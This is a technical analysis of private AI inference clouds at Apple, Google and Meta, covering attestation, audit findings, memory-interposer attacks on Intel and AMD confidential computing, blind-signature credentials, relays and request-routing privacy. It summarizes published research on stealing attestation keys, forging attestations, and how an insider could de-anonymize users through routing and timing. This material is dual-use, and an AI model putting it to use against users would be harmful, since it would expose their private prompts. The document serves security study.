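Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay in publishing each release, and hire an outside firm to review and publicly vouch for any release it could not publish on time. This would be a sensible rule for Apple too. Without such a review, a log discourages attacks that someone may eventually discover, but it does not stop an attacker who needs only a few weeks and doesn't mind being discovered later.

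### Google's internal check

Google's phones rely on a public key built into their software. They do not verify the chip's report themselves, and Google's own systems do that instead:

1. The frontend server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the service that manages tasks across Google's network.
2. Borg Prime verifies the attestation and gives the server a temporary token.
3. Keystore, the service that holds the private key, decrypts data for the server only if the server presents a valid token.

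A rogue administrator would have to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or Google's AI chips to get around this, and Google protects each with separate procedures. However, the phone cannot distinguish a genuine server from one that Borg Prime has wrongly approved. At launch in November 2025, Google's own systems also determined which software was acceptable. Google pointed to an outside audit as a first step and said independent verification would follow.

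Ten consultants carried out that audit, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent about 20 of their 100 person-days on a dedicated review of attestation and encryption. The AMD confidential-computing platform was out of scope, so the audit provides little information about the hardware that produces the attestations.

In its report for Google, NCC Group listed 11 findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a machine's memory, in one case by sending it unlimited attestation data before the secure connection began. The third was the timing leak in the relay. One low-risk finding was that the library did not verify a complete record of the messages that set up a connection, which might make some attacks possible. The code that checked certificates from Android phones was also fragile. Google said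 it was working on the findings.

NCC Group found nothing of high severity in Google's system, but this does not show that it is safer than Meta's, because the two firms used different rating scales. Hess and colleagues also treated Meta's engineers as attackers with physical access to the servers, whereas NCC Group accepted that users have to trust Google as a whole.

NCC Group's comments on Google's transparency log are more worrying than the findings it listed. Google publishes hashes of its server software before that software handles any prompts. But auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify what was running, so only Google and people it admitted could do this. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to tell whether a signing key belonged to Google, and an auditor who followed them would have accepted an attacker's key. It was also unclear whether the log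 covered every configuration file that affects security, a kind of gap that Hess and colleagues found at Meta.

Google promised that future releases would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. It also promised to make more code and binaries available for inspection and to extend its bug bounty program to the system, which would pay people for finding vulnerabilities in it. It gave no dates. The first promise is the most important, and a fair test of it is whether an expert with no access to Google's internal systems can match a running server to software they can examine.

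The table compares Google's system as NCC Group described it in November 2025 with Meta's as of October 2026, so Meta had almost a year longer to make improvements.

| Question | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Which keys does the phone start from? | Google's | AMD's and Cloudflare's |
| Who verifies the first server's attestation? | Borg Prime | The phone |
| Who verifies the other servers? | Borg Prime, which gives them tokens | The orchestrator |
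| Who keeps the public log? | Google | Cloudflare |
| Who can examine the server software? | Google and auditors it admits | Eligible researchers, sometimes after a delay |
| Who could get a malicious release approved? | Google alone | Meta with Cloudflare's help, or Meta alone if it logs the release and nobody notices |

Meta's design gives users better protection against the provider itself, because the phone does more of the checking and Meta has to leave evidence in another company's log. But it relies heavily on the signing keys in AMD's chips staying secret, and someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and forge an attestation.

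## Physical attacks on running servers

Intel and AMD processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory, so a probe on the wires between the processor and a memory module should pick up only ciphertext. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that they could use this ciphertext and cheap equipment to read protected memory and steal the keys that Intel machines use to sign their attestations.

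### How encrypted memory leaks

Both companies' server chips use deterministic encryption. With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The address is part of the calculation, so the same data at different addresses produces different ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the 2025 attacks.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes one of four values to the same address. An attacker with an interposer first gives the program inputs that produce known values and records the ciphertext for each.

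| Value | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 87 |
| 3 | 39 |

The program then processes a secret, and the interposer records 14, 87, 14. The attacker looks these values up in the table and reads 1, 2, 1 without learning the encryption key.

Real chips encrypt 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, far too many for a dictionary. The attack therefore works only where a program chooses among a few values, as it does when it signs something. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a new secret number k. To save time, the program prepares a small table and uses a few bits of k at a time to decide which entry to fetch. An attacker who records the ciphertexts while the program fills the table can recognize each entry when the program fetches it, and so learns k. The signature s satisfies

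s × k = h + r × d (mod n),

where d is the private key and the attacker can find out h, r and n. Suppose 1, 2, 1 are the base-4 digits of k, so that k = 16 + 8 + 1 = 25, and that n = 101, h = 2, r = 6 and s = 3. The left side is 75, so 6 × d has to leave a remainder of 73 when divided by 101. The private key is 29, because 6 × 29 = 174 = 101 + 73.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers (a TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM) resisted this by varying the encryption on every write. But that version covered only 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted its server chips to cover up to 1 TB. The paper on the TEE.fail attack says Intel switched to deterministic encryption to reach that size. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing chips.

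The server chips also do not guarantee freshness, so the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops a malicious hypervisor from restoring an old page, but it does not stop a device on the memory wires from restoring old ciphertext. The processor then decrypts that ciphertext without detecting the change.

### Three attacks in 2025

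Attacks through the memory wires date back to at least 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, learned about a protected program's secrets from the addresses it used. Earlier work estimated that equipment for tapping memory cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues showed that it costs far less. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

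| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Stole an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; falsified AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; stole signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
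| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Took over Intel confidential VMs and forged their measurements |

WireTap is a passive attack that observes data without altering it. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack obtained a key in under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers tried it on four blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid attestation. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its members share.

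Battering RAM interferes with a server's memory. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, but KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

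TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory, and therefore to the chips that AI services now use. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as a provider's administrators usually do. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in a report that Schneier quotes, to 15 minutes, from the Ritual engineer.

AMD's newest server chips include ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. AMD added it because software attackers could also learn secrets by watching ciphertext change, a weakness Wilke examines in a doctoral thesis. The feature does not stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running in an AMD confidential VM, even though its developers had designed the code to resist timing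 attacks.

### What one stolen key is worth

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets the prompts on that server, and one who steals an Intel attestation key can also forge attestations for servers that do not exist.

Intel certifies a provisioning key for each processor. The processor uses that key to certify a second key, which signs attestations. Chuang and colleagues could use the provisioning key to certify their own signing keys and produce any attestation they liked on an ordinary computer with no TEE. In one test they forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust level, "UpToDate". In the toy example from the first section, a fake server could claim a measurement of 327, whatever software it was running.

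The attacker can buy a server, extract its key, and use it to make any number of fake machines pass as genuine, as with the AMD chips in the audit of Meta's system. If a phone accepts every genuine Intel chip, the provider's guards and cameras don't prevent this attack, but someone who controls the network still has to send prompts to the fake server.

AMD's design limits the damage somewhat, because TEE.fail took keys from a program inside the VM, not the key the chip uses to sign attestations. An attacker who steals the VM's private key can read prompts encrypted to it but cannot forge new attestations. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive these signing keys.

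A stolen processor key can also undermine the check on the GPU. A GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but the reports in the TEE.fail tests were not tied to a particular VM. Normally, the processor's attestation shows that the VM contains software that checks its GPU. An attacker who forges that attestation can leave out the software and pair the forgery with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

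Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, including a chat interface for a language model. Both appeared to run on protected Nvidia hardware but actually ran without TEE protection, and the attack did not require breaking the GPU.

### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

Before September 2026, the published interposer attacks on DDR5 memory could only observe memory traffic. Then *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) presented an interposer that drops chosen writes, so that the processor later reads old data as if it were new. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. Once it is installed, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

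On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps a table of which memory each VM may use and blanks every new page of the table before using it. DDRop drops the writes that blank the page, so entries the attacker prepared beforehand stay in place. The attacker's VM can then reach memory that belongs to others.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- They switched another user's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plaintext. They could not choose the exact value they wrote, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the VM's attestation looked unchanged.
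- They started a VM with software of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed the false measurement, so they did not have to steal a key.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. It would stop the attack on another user's VM, but not the forged measurement, because the forgery changes only data encrypted with the key of the attacker's own VM. A provider that turns on this mode therefore still cannot rely on attestation to exclude a malicious VM. DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

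Software attacks are easier to fix than physical ones. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that worked every time and let a malicious cloud company read confidential VMs on AMD servers and forge their attestations without touching the machine. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that AMD listed firmware updates for three generations of its processors. A phone can then reject servers that lack the update. No comparable update exists for deterministic encryption or missing freshness, so today's servers will keep these weaknesses until they are retired.

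### "Out of scope" and the state-level attacker

Intel and AMD responded to DDRop as they had to the 2025 attacks, saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel grouped WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail in its statement. Between them, these three attacks affect Intel server processors from third-generation Xeon to Xeon 6.

The exclusion is reasonable for a company that worries mainly about hackers and other cloud customers. The Ritual engineer points out that Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider with a briefcase of equipment would struggle to reach a particular server. The engineer also argues that such an attack is "loud", since several people must know about it and one of them may talk.

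A state-level attacker has better ways to reach a server than sneaking into the data center. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians and contractors who already have access, devices or altered memory modules added during shipping, and government orders to open the server room. The Battering RAM researchers gave SecurityWeek a similar list. DDRop requires only brief access, which a recruited technician could get during an ordinary repair.

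Price is no longer much of an obstacle either. AMD had justified the exclusion partly by the resources such attacks needed, but DDRop's parts cost $159, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs and code. For a government, the main obstacles are recruiting someone and the risk of discovery. An interposer stays in the machine and would be visible in a photograph, so inspecting the machine after every repair is a better defense against it than anything in the processor.

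The vendors' reply is weakest against stolen keys. Intel and AMD assume that the owner of a server will guard it. A user who relies on a data center's guards has to know that the server is there, but a standard attestation does not show who owns the server or where it is. The Ritual engineer says that anyone can run Google's published VM firmware in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

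In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that an attacker can divert some attested connections from the intended server to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found the problem and tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, none of which prevented this kind of relay. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Sakurai argues that diversion to another machine with the same approved software is dangerous mainly if an attacker can physically reach that machine, which again makes its location important.

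### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, proposed a way to show that a confidential VM is running in a particular provider's data center. It combines the processor's attestation with evidence from the server's security chip, the TPM, for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. A virtual TPM, which is a software version that serves one VM, connects the two. In the stronger of their two designs, a customer rents a whole server and the check works like this:

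1. As the server starts, it records measurements of its firmware, hypervisor and virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
3. The confidential VM puts the same hash into its own attestation, which rests on Intel's keys.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives an attestation from the VM and a signed statement from the virtual TPM.
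5. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, compares the key hashes, and confirms that the two sets of measurements agree.

Every machine with the same software has the same measurements (327 in the toy example), so the measurements alone would not identify the server. The provider's certificate identifies the physical machine, and the key hash connects the VM to that machine.

This is meant to stop an attacker who runs the VM at home and forwards the verifier's TPM challenges to a rented server in a real data center. To forward them, the attacker would have to change the rented server's host software. That would change the measurements, and the virtual TPM's key would stop working.

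Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times. On Google Cloud, a statement from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, Intel's attestation 0.05 seconds, and a comparison of measurements about 0.2 seconds, for a total they give as roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and attestation on their own server took about 1.1 seconds, so running every step in sequence on similar hardware could take almost two seconds. This delay would be noticeable before a short AI reply, but a phone could do the check in advance, and some steps can run at the same time.

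The prototype works with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP measures a VM when it starts but lacks registers like TDX's for measuring software that loads later, so the method does not yet work on Meta's servers, which use SEV-SNP. Of the five cloud companies compared, only Google fully supported both designs.

Proof of Cloud still relies on several assumptions about the provider:

- It does not tamper with its own servers, and it keeps attackers away from them.
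- It issues TPM certificates only for machines that are really in its data centers.
- Nobody altered the machine before it arrived.
- Someone erases its sensitive keys if it leaves.

Rezabek and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for ordinary business customers, but much less so if a government orders the attack or one employee acts alone, because the company is then not weighing those losses and gains. An interposer in a genuine Google server would also be inside the right building, so the server would pass Proof of Cloud.

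Another limit is that the method's formal security proof assumes an attacker cannot forge the hardware's signatures. TEE.fail made such forgery possible with stolen Intel keys. An attacker with such a key would still need matching evidence from a TPM that the provider has certified, which makes the attack harder, but the proof does not cover this case.

### Simpler ways to vouch for a server

Sakurai proposes a lighter scheme, TEE Anchor. An organization signs a list of its processors' unique numbers, and the verifier checks that the number in an attestation is on the list. This adds about 5 milliseconds and needs no TPM. It should also work against keys stolen from processors outside the organization, because the vendor's certificate ties each key to its processor, whose number would not be on the list. Meta's published hashes of its AMD chip certificates serve a similar purpose.

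| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider, through its TPM certificates | Slower, and so far only for Intel |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for Intel |
| AMD's cloud provider keys | AMD, for cloud companies that register with it | Only for AMD, and apparently not open to other organizations |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that signs its own list | Does not check the host's software |
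| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses who visit the machine, with a shared registry | Slow and costly to add machines |

Rezabek and colleagues argue that an ownership certificate is too weak by itself, because a rogue insider could run an altered hypervisor on a properly certified machine. Sakurai's objection to TPM-based designs is that a TPM brings its own vulnerabilities, some of which an attacker can exploit remotely. Both points are sound, which suggests using a list of approved processors as the minimum and adding checks on the host where the hardware supports them.

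These methods all make attacks harder by shrinking the set of useful machines. Instead of attacking any Intel server it buys, an agency has to reach one that the provider has approved or get its own machine approved. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who get into the organization's machines through poor management or the supply chain, so the inspections and ceremonies from the earlier sections are still necessary.

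### What carries over to Apple's own chips

WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop target Intel or AMD processors. They are directly relevant to the AMD systems at Meta and Google and to the Intel processors in Apple's servers at Google, although the risk depends on the generation of chip and memory. None of the four teams demonstrated its attack on Apple's own server chips.

The general danger also applies to Apple's nodes, and Apple's threat model already assumes that a skilled attacker will sometimes read data from a running node. It is not publicly known whether a dictionary or old ciphertext would help. These techniques matter only if a chip encrypts its main memory in a similar way. The Ritual engineer notes that Darkbloom, a project that runs AI models on ordinary Macs, relies on the operating system for isolation, not on encrypted memory. If Apple's nodes work like those Macs,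 an attacker who tapped the memory would not need a dictionary.

Apple has a clearer advantage against stolen keys. Its phones accept only nodes that have been through the certificate ceremony, so a key from a Mac bought in a shop should be useless. An attacker would have to extract the key from an approved node, and that key should let them impersonate only that node. Rezabek and colleagues compare their idea to Apple's hardware program because both have someone vouch for the physical machine as well as its software.

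The lack of a published attack on Apple's nodes is only weak evidence that they are safer. Researchers can buy Intel and AMD servers and take them apart, but Apple does not sell its nodes. A state-level attacker might obtain one by intercepting a shipment or recruiting an employee, and would have no reason to publish what it found. Breaking into one node would yield only the prompts that reach it, so the attacker would next try to steer a target's requests to that node.

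## Spreading requests so that no user can be singled out

Target diffusion is Apple's name for routing requests so that nobody can steer them to particular nodes based on their user or content. It has five parts. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how each part works.

| Part | What it does | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Request metadata without identity | Keeps the load balancer from learning whose request it is routing | Apple alone, by changing the phone's software |
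| Relay run by another company | Hides the phone's network address from Apple | The relay company and Apple together |
| Single-use credential | Shows that a request is legitimate without naming the user | Apple's token issuer and gateway together, by matching times or giving one user a special key |
| Encryption to a few nodes | Limits what one compromised node can decrypt | The load balancer and a compromised node, with help from someone who can identify the user |
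| Audit of node selection | Reveals a load balancer that favors certain nodes | The load balancer and whoever collects the statistics |

### Hiding the sender

The load balancer sees only a request's metadata, which Apple limits to what routing requires and which contains nothing that identifies the user or device. The phone's software sets the metadata, so users depend on Apple not to add an identifying field in a later update. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5 use the published protocol, apart from some differences in how they handle credentials.

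The relays that hide phones' network addresses from Apple and Meta use a protocol called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). Cloudflare, an operator of such relays, describes the encryption, which works like this:

1. The phone encrypts the request with the public key of a gateway at the provider and sends it to the relay.
2. The relay removes the phone's address and forwards the rest, which it can't read.
3. The gateway decrypts this outer layer and passes the request on. The prompt inside is still encrypted to a node.
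4. The reply returns through the relay, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the gateway have.

This protection fails if the relay company and the provider compare records. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as Apple's relay operators and points out that if they colluded with Apple, a targeted user's request could be sent to a compromised node.

Google also uses Fastly and Cloudflare, and Meta uses Fastly. An agency with access to Fastly's systems would therefore have half of what it needs to identify users of all three services, at least for the traffic Fastly carries. Google's version uses a different protocol, MASQUE, which tunnels a whole connection through the proxy. Bender's *Supporting Google Private AI Compute with Privacy-Preserving Edge Infrastructure* describes the same aim for Fastly's part in it, that no single company should have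 both a user's identity and the content of the request.

The main safeguard against collusion between the companies is a contract. Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess et al., 2025), put collusion between Fastly and Meta out of scope for this reason. NCC Group rated the same risk at Google as informational, its lowest level. It reasoned that a proxy company would be breaching its contract, that both companies would suffer if anyone found out, and that few attackers could break into both. But it also named a court order as the most likely route to such collaboration, and contracts and reputation offer little protection against a court order. NCC Group expected Google's planned verifiable attestation to make even this attack detectable, but Google had not yet put it in place in November 2025.

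### Credentials that nobody can trace

The provider has to stop strangers from using up its computing power, but with an ordinary login it would know who sent each request. Apple and Google control access without identifying users by using RSA blind signatures, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it.

The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. (This is what "mod n" means below.) The phone invents a random token and hashes it to a number m. Then:

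1. The phone picks a random number r and sends the issuer b = m × r^e (mod n).
2. The issuer checks that the device is eligible and returns b^d = m^d × r^(ed) = m^d × r (mod n).
3. The phone divides by r. This leaves s = m^d (mod n), an ordinary signature on m.
4. When the phone makes a request, it presents the token and s. The gateway checks that s^e = m (mod n).

For a toy example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The phone has m = 5 and picks r = 2.

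- It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
- The phone divides 28 by 2 and gets the signature 14.
- The gateway computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

If the issuer and the gateway combined their records, they would have 7 and 28 from the issuer and 5 and 14 from the gateway. Another phone with m = 8 and r = 14 would have sent 8 × 14³ = 21,952, which also leaves a remainder of 7, so the issuer's record fits both tokens equally well. With real keys, the record fits practically every token equally well, so no amount of computing power can identify the matching one.

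Apple's identity service gives each device a long-lived token, which the device exchanges through the relay for a batch of one-time tokens. Each request carries a one-time token, which the gateway checks, and the long-lived token, which only the node can decrypt. Apple includes the long-lived token so that it can act against abuse in the future.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's service accepted a "one-time" token between two and five times. Such reuse weakens Apple's control over its servers more than it weakens privacy, because the researchers had to restore the used token from a backup, which ordinary phones don't do. Tokens from a different Mac also worked, although Apple's documentation said the service checked that the two kinds of token belonged together. The node also didn't check the signature on the long-lived token, even though the published source code contains that check.

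Each one-time token comes with a salt, a random value that can be used to link it to the long-lived token it came from. Making that link requires the salt and both tokens, and Apple gives all three only to the node that handles the request. A compromised node could therefore recognize that two requests came from the same device, although it still wouldn't know whose device it was.

Blind signatures also depend on everyone using the same issuer key. If Meta gave one user a special key, any token valid under that key would identify the user. Trail of Bits found that Meta could do this with its credential keys, which WhatsApp fetched about every two days, and with its OHTTP keys, which WhatsApp fetched daily. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), Fastly now distributes both sets of keys. Meta would now need Fastly's help to give one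 user a different key.

Meta's credentials use elliptic curves instead of RSA, and the phone hides its token by adding a mask. With ordinary numbers, suppose the issuer's secret key is 3, the token hashes to 5 and the phone's mask is 4. The phone sends 5 + 4 = 9, and the issuer returns 3 × 9 = 27. The phone subtracts 12, which it can calculate from its mask and the issuer's public key, and is left with 15. The issuer later accepts the token because 3 × 5 = 15. (On a real curve, nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret key from these values.)

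A phone using Meta's scheme cannot tell whether the issuer's answer is correct, whereas a phone using RSA can check the signature itself. A malicious issuer could therefore send one user a wrong answer and later identify that user by the token that failed. Trail of Bits recommended that the issuer prove each answer correct, and it lists the flaw as fixed.

It lists another problem as unresolved. Nothing prevented WhatsApp's code from writing tokens to its logs, which Meta engineers with the right permissions can search. An engineer who found a user's token there could identify that user's requests without Fastly's help. Meta replied that it relies on code review and collecting little data.

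### How much a few compromised nodes can read

Apple's phones encrypt each request only to the small set of nodes that the load balancer suggests. If all nodes shared one decryption key, an attacker who stole it from any of them could decrypt every request. Apple's 2024 design post does not give the size of these sets.

Some illustrative figures show what this achieves. Suppose a service has 10,000 nodes, an attacker has compromised 10 of them, and the load balancer spreads requests evenly. If one node reads each request, the chance of exposure is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Someone who sends 20 requests a day sends 7,300 in a year, and the chance that at least one of them reaches a compromised node is

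1 − 0.999^7300 ≈ 0.999,

or 99.9%. The chance passes 50% after only five weeks.

Some requests need several nodes. If eight nodes see the plaintext, the chance of exposure per request rises to 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%.

| Exposure for someone who sends 20 requests a day | One node reads each request | Eight nodes read each request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per request | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Chance of at least one exposure in 30 days | 45% | 99% |
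| Average number of exposed requests in a year | 7 | 58 |

Encrypting a request to a larger set of nodes can increase the risk of exposure, even if only one node processes it. Suppose a phone encrypts a request to eight nodes and the load balancer forwards it to one of them. The other seven could decrypt it but never receive it. An attacker who also controls the load balancer can send a copy to any compromised node in the set, which raises the chance of exposure from 0.1% to 0.8%.

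Diffusion therefore stops the attacker from choosing whose prompts to read and from linking them to an account, but it does not prevent all exposure. In this example, ten compromised nodes yield a random thousandth of everyone's requests, and over a year almost every regular user has at least one prompt exposed. That sample is nearly useless to an agency that wants to read what a particular minister writes tomorrow, but it may be quite valuable to one that collects prompts in bulk and searches them later.

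Meta's arrangement protects users less well for some features. Its gateway chooses a node while the phone is still anonymous, but with these features the phone then connects to that node directly, and Meta may see the phone's network address. In that case Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of nodes to choose from, and strict limits on retries.

The retry limit matters because without it, an insider could keep breaking a user's connection until the phone reached a compromised node. With the same illustrative figures, one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, while 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. With strict limits, direct connections still make it hard to choose a victim, but they no longer hide the user's identity, because an insider who has compromised a node can use the address to help work out whose prompt has arrived.

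### Checking that the selection is fair

An attacker who controls the load balancer could offer compromised nodes to everyone. Apple says its node selection is "statistically auditable" to guard against this. An auditor would record which nodes the load balancer chose and look for any chosen too often.

Suppose the auditor records 1,000 selections of a single node, and each node is due 0.1% of them. A given node should appear about once. If X is the number of times it appears, the probability of ten or more appearances by chance is

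P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000 − k) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

where k runs from 10 to 1,000 and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k selections out of 1,000. That is about once in nine million trials. An auditor who watches all 10,000 nodes will see more coincidences, but some node will reach ten by chance in only about one audit in 900.

A smaller bias is harder to detect. A node with double its fair share would appear about twice, but an honest node appears at least twice 26% of the time. The auditor therefore needs more data. Over 100,000 selections, an honest node should appear about 100 times, give or take about 10, so 200 appearances would be obvious. The attacker also gains little from such a small bias, since doubling the share of all ten compromised nodes raises exposure only to 0.2%.

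Real audits would be more complicated because Apple's load balancer picks the nodes most likely to be ready. Honest nodes therefore won't all get equal shares of requests, and the auditor needs to know what shares to expect.

The data must also come from a source the attacker doesn't control. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary on Apple's 2024 announcement, argues that an attacker who controls both the load balancer and a node should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditor collects them from the network. Records on users' phones might also work. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, Apple reorganized its security guide in July 2026, and the new contents include an "Apple Intelligence Report" with transparency data from users' devices. If the report identifies the nodes for each request, volunteers could pool their reports and run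 the audit without relying on Apple's servers.

An audit of the load balancer is only useful while users stay anonymous. If the load balancer can recognize one user, it can steer that user's requests and treat everyone else fairly, so the auditor sees no bias. Otherwise, it can only steer requests by biasing its choices for everybody, including the auditor.

Suppose the service handles 20 million requests a day, or 2,000 per node, and the attacker steers one user's 20 daily requests to a single node. The node's load rises by 1%. Its load would normally vary by about 45 requests from day to day, so the extra 20 would not stand out. Trail of Bits thought an attacker might identify users through a side channel while also controlling the load balancer, but expected the cost to stop anyone except a nation-state.

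### When the prompt or its timing identifies the user

These measures don't hide names that appear in the prompt itself, which NCC Group calls unavoidable for inference services. In the earlier example, an agency with 10 compromised nodes could search every request those nodes receive for one person's name. It couldn't choose which of that person's requests to read, but it would receive one about every 50 days on average.

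Timing can identify a user even when the prompt doesn't. Before a phone sends Google a request, it asks an issuing server to sign its blinded tokens, and that server receives the device's certificate. The inference server receives the request but not the certificate. In an example from NCC Group, only one person is using the system, so Google could match the request to the device by comparing the times at which the two servers were contacted.

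On a busy system, many devices could match a given request. But the phone goes through a four-step handshake, and each step narrows the period in which the matching request can arrive. If 500 devices start a connection every second and that period is two seconds long, there are about 1,000 candidates. If one device starts a connection every minute, there is usually only one candidate.

Unusual habits make a user even easier to single out. NCC Group mentions people who regularly upload large documents, always send two requests at once, or follow a large request with another as soon as the first finishes. An insider could compare these patterns at the two servers and gradually learn which device they come from.

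NCC Group rated the exploitability of this finding as low, but it considered timing attacks the most prominent remaining threat to users' privacy, because a lone insider might carry one out and would be unlikely to get caught. Google's reply that other users add enough noise is reasonable for an ordinary user at a busy hour, but weaker for someone with unusual habits or for a feature that few people use. Google was also developing a mitigation.

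Requests become much easier to trace if an attacker can tell that several came from the same person. Suppose a million people use a service, and an agency can see which phones contact the relay and when. The timing of one request leaves 1,000 possible senders. For two requests from the same person, the agency can compare the two lists, and on average only about one other user would be on both by chance. With three requests, the chance that anyone else is on all three lists is about one in a thousand. (This assumes that people use the service at unrelated times, which is a little generous to the attacker.)

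Links between requests matter even when no name is attached. Google's design starts a new session for every prompt, which NCC Group says prevents Google from telling whether two requests came from the same user. Meta lets a phone use one credential for a limited number of requests, so Meta can link those requests to each other. Apple's salt lets a compromised node do the same, but only with requests that reach it.

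An attacker can also shrink the crowd deliberately. Phones connect to WhatsApp through about 100 regional entry points, and Trail of Bits describes how a Meta engineer could exploit this:

1. The engineer sends all private requests from the target's region to one data center for a short time.
2. The engineer reduces the number of machines serving requests there.
3. Phones fetch a new credential at a fairly predictable time before they first use it, so the engineer matches the target's credential request to an anonymous prompt.
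4. To check the match, the engineer sends the target a message that should lead to another request, and watches for it.

If this left 20 machines and one of them was compromised, each request would have a 5% chance of exposure instead of 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 20 requests would be exposed is 64%.

Trail of Bits rated this finding informational and recommended that no employee be able to both change the routing and read the relevant logs. It also suggested randomizing how long credentials last. Meta had not fixed the problem when the audit ended, but said it would change how phones fetch credentials and that such attacks would become difficult as more people used the service. That is probably true in large countries but less reassuring in a region with few users, where Meta's ordinary records of country codes, device types and connection delays could narrow the group further.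 Meta said it had seen no evidence that the logs it collects could be used this way.

### Long conversations and agents

The exposure figures so far treat each request as separate, which suits a single email summary. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software along the way, need more machines and have to remember what happened earlier. ConductAtlas records three relevant additions to the contents of Apple's guide:

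- PCC Agent runs workflows on "proxy nodes" and coordinates the use of tools on other nodes.
- Multi-Turn Agent handles conversations over a persistent connection and keeps a limited amount of state between requests.
- Transitive trust lets a node check other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device.

Their effect on exposure depends on which nodes receive what. The table applies the earlier figures, 10 compromised nodes out of 10,000, to a conversation with 20 user messages.

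| Arrangement | Chance that a compromised node sees something | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| One node handles the whole conversation | 0.1% | All 20 messages |
| A new node handles each message, without the history | 2% | Usually one message |
| A new node handles each message, and the phone resends the history | 2% | Everything up to that point |
| One node coordinates seven others that run tools | 0.8% | The whole conversation, or the part a tool needs |

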